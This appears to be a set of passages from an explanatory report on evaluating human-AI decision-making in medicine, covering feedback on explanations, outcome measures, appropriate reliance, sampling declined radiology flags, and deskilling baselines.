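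When people received explanations without feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.30, but it came from only 24 results and its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. People may need to find out when explanations are wrong before they can use them well. But no study had randomly varied whether people received feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. A hospital that tests a system for one afternoon should still report early and late cases separately, because averaging them can hide improvement.

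### Common traps

A tool can improve the record without improving the decision, as may have happened with the longer notes in the 2025 study of AI Consult. A better test would use evidence that the tool doesn't shape, such as laboratory results, later diagnoses or an interview with the patient. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, three independent adjudicators assessed the physicians' diagnoses. Physicians listed a correct diagnosis among their first three in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without it. Longer notes would not have raised that score, but simulated consultations can't show whether real patients recover sooner.

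Acceptance is easy to count, but it doesn't show whether decisions improved, because a person can accept every harmless suggestion and every dangerous one. Trust questionnaires don't show this either. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that someone may trust a system because it agrees with her, or rely on one she distrusts because she has to. They found 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when it was right and not when it was wrong. Twenty of these studied novices, so even the better measures have mostly been used with people unlike the radiologists and controllers who would use such systems.

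The hospital can't calculate either switch rate if the outcomes of declined flags are unknown, as they still are in the German PRAIM study. Checking every declined flag may cost too much, but a random sample can give a rough estimate. Suppose radiologists decline 1,000 flags, and the hospital investigates a random 200 of them and finds four missed cancers. The best estimate is 20 missed cancers among the 1,000, with a 95% interval from roughly 5 to 50. That interval is wide, but it would show whether radiologists had declined hundreds of flags that were cancers.

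The baselines can also change. Suppose a person and an AI together get 87% of cases right every year, while the person's accuracy without the AI falls from 80% to 75% because she gets less practice. The apparent benefit of the AI grows from 7 points to 12, although the decisions are no better and she is less able to catch the AI's errors. If the AI instead teaches her enough to reach 85% on her own, its apparent benefit shrinks to 2 points.

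The analysis of generative AI doesn't show which of these is more common, because its estimates don't cover learning or the loss of skill. A hospital can find out for itself by testing its doctors without the AI every few months and comparing their scores with those from before the system arrived. It should also retest the AI then and after every update, since a better model raises the score that doctor and AI together have to beat.
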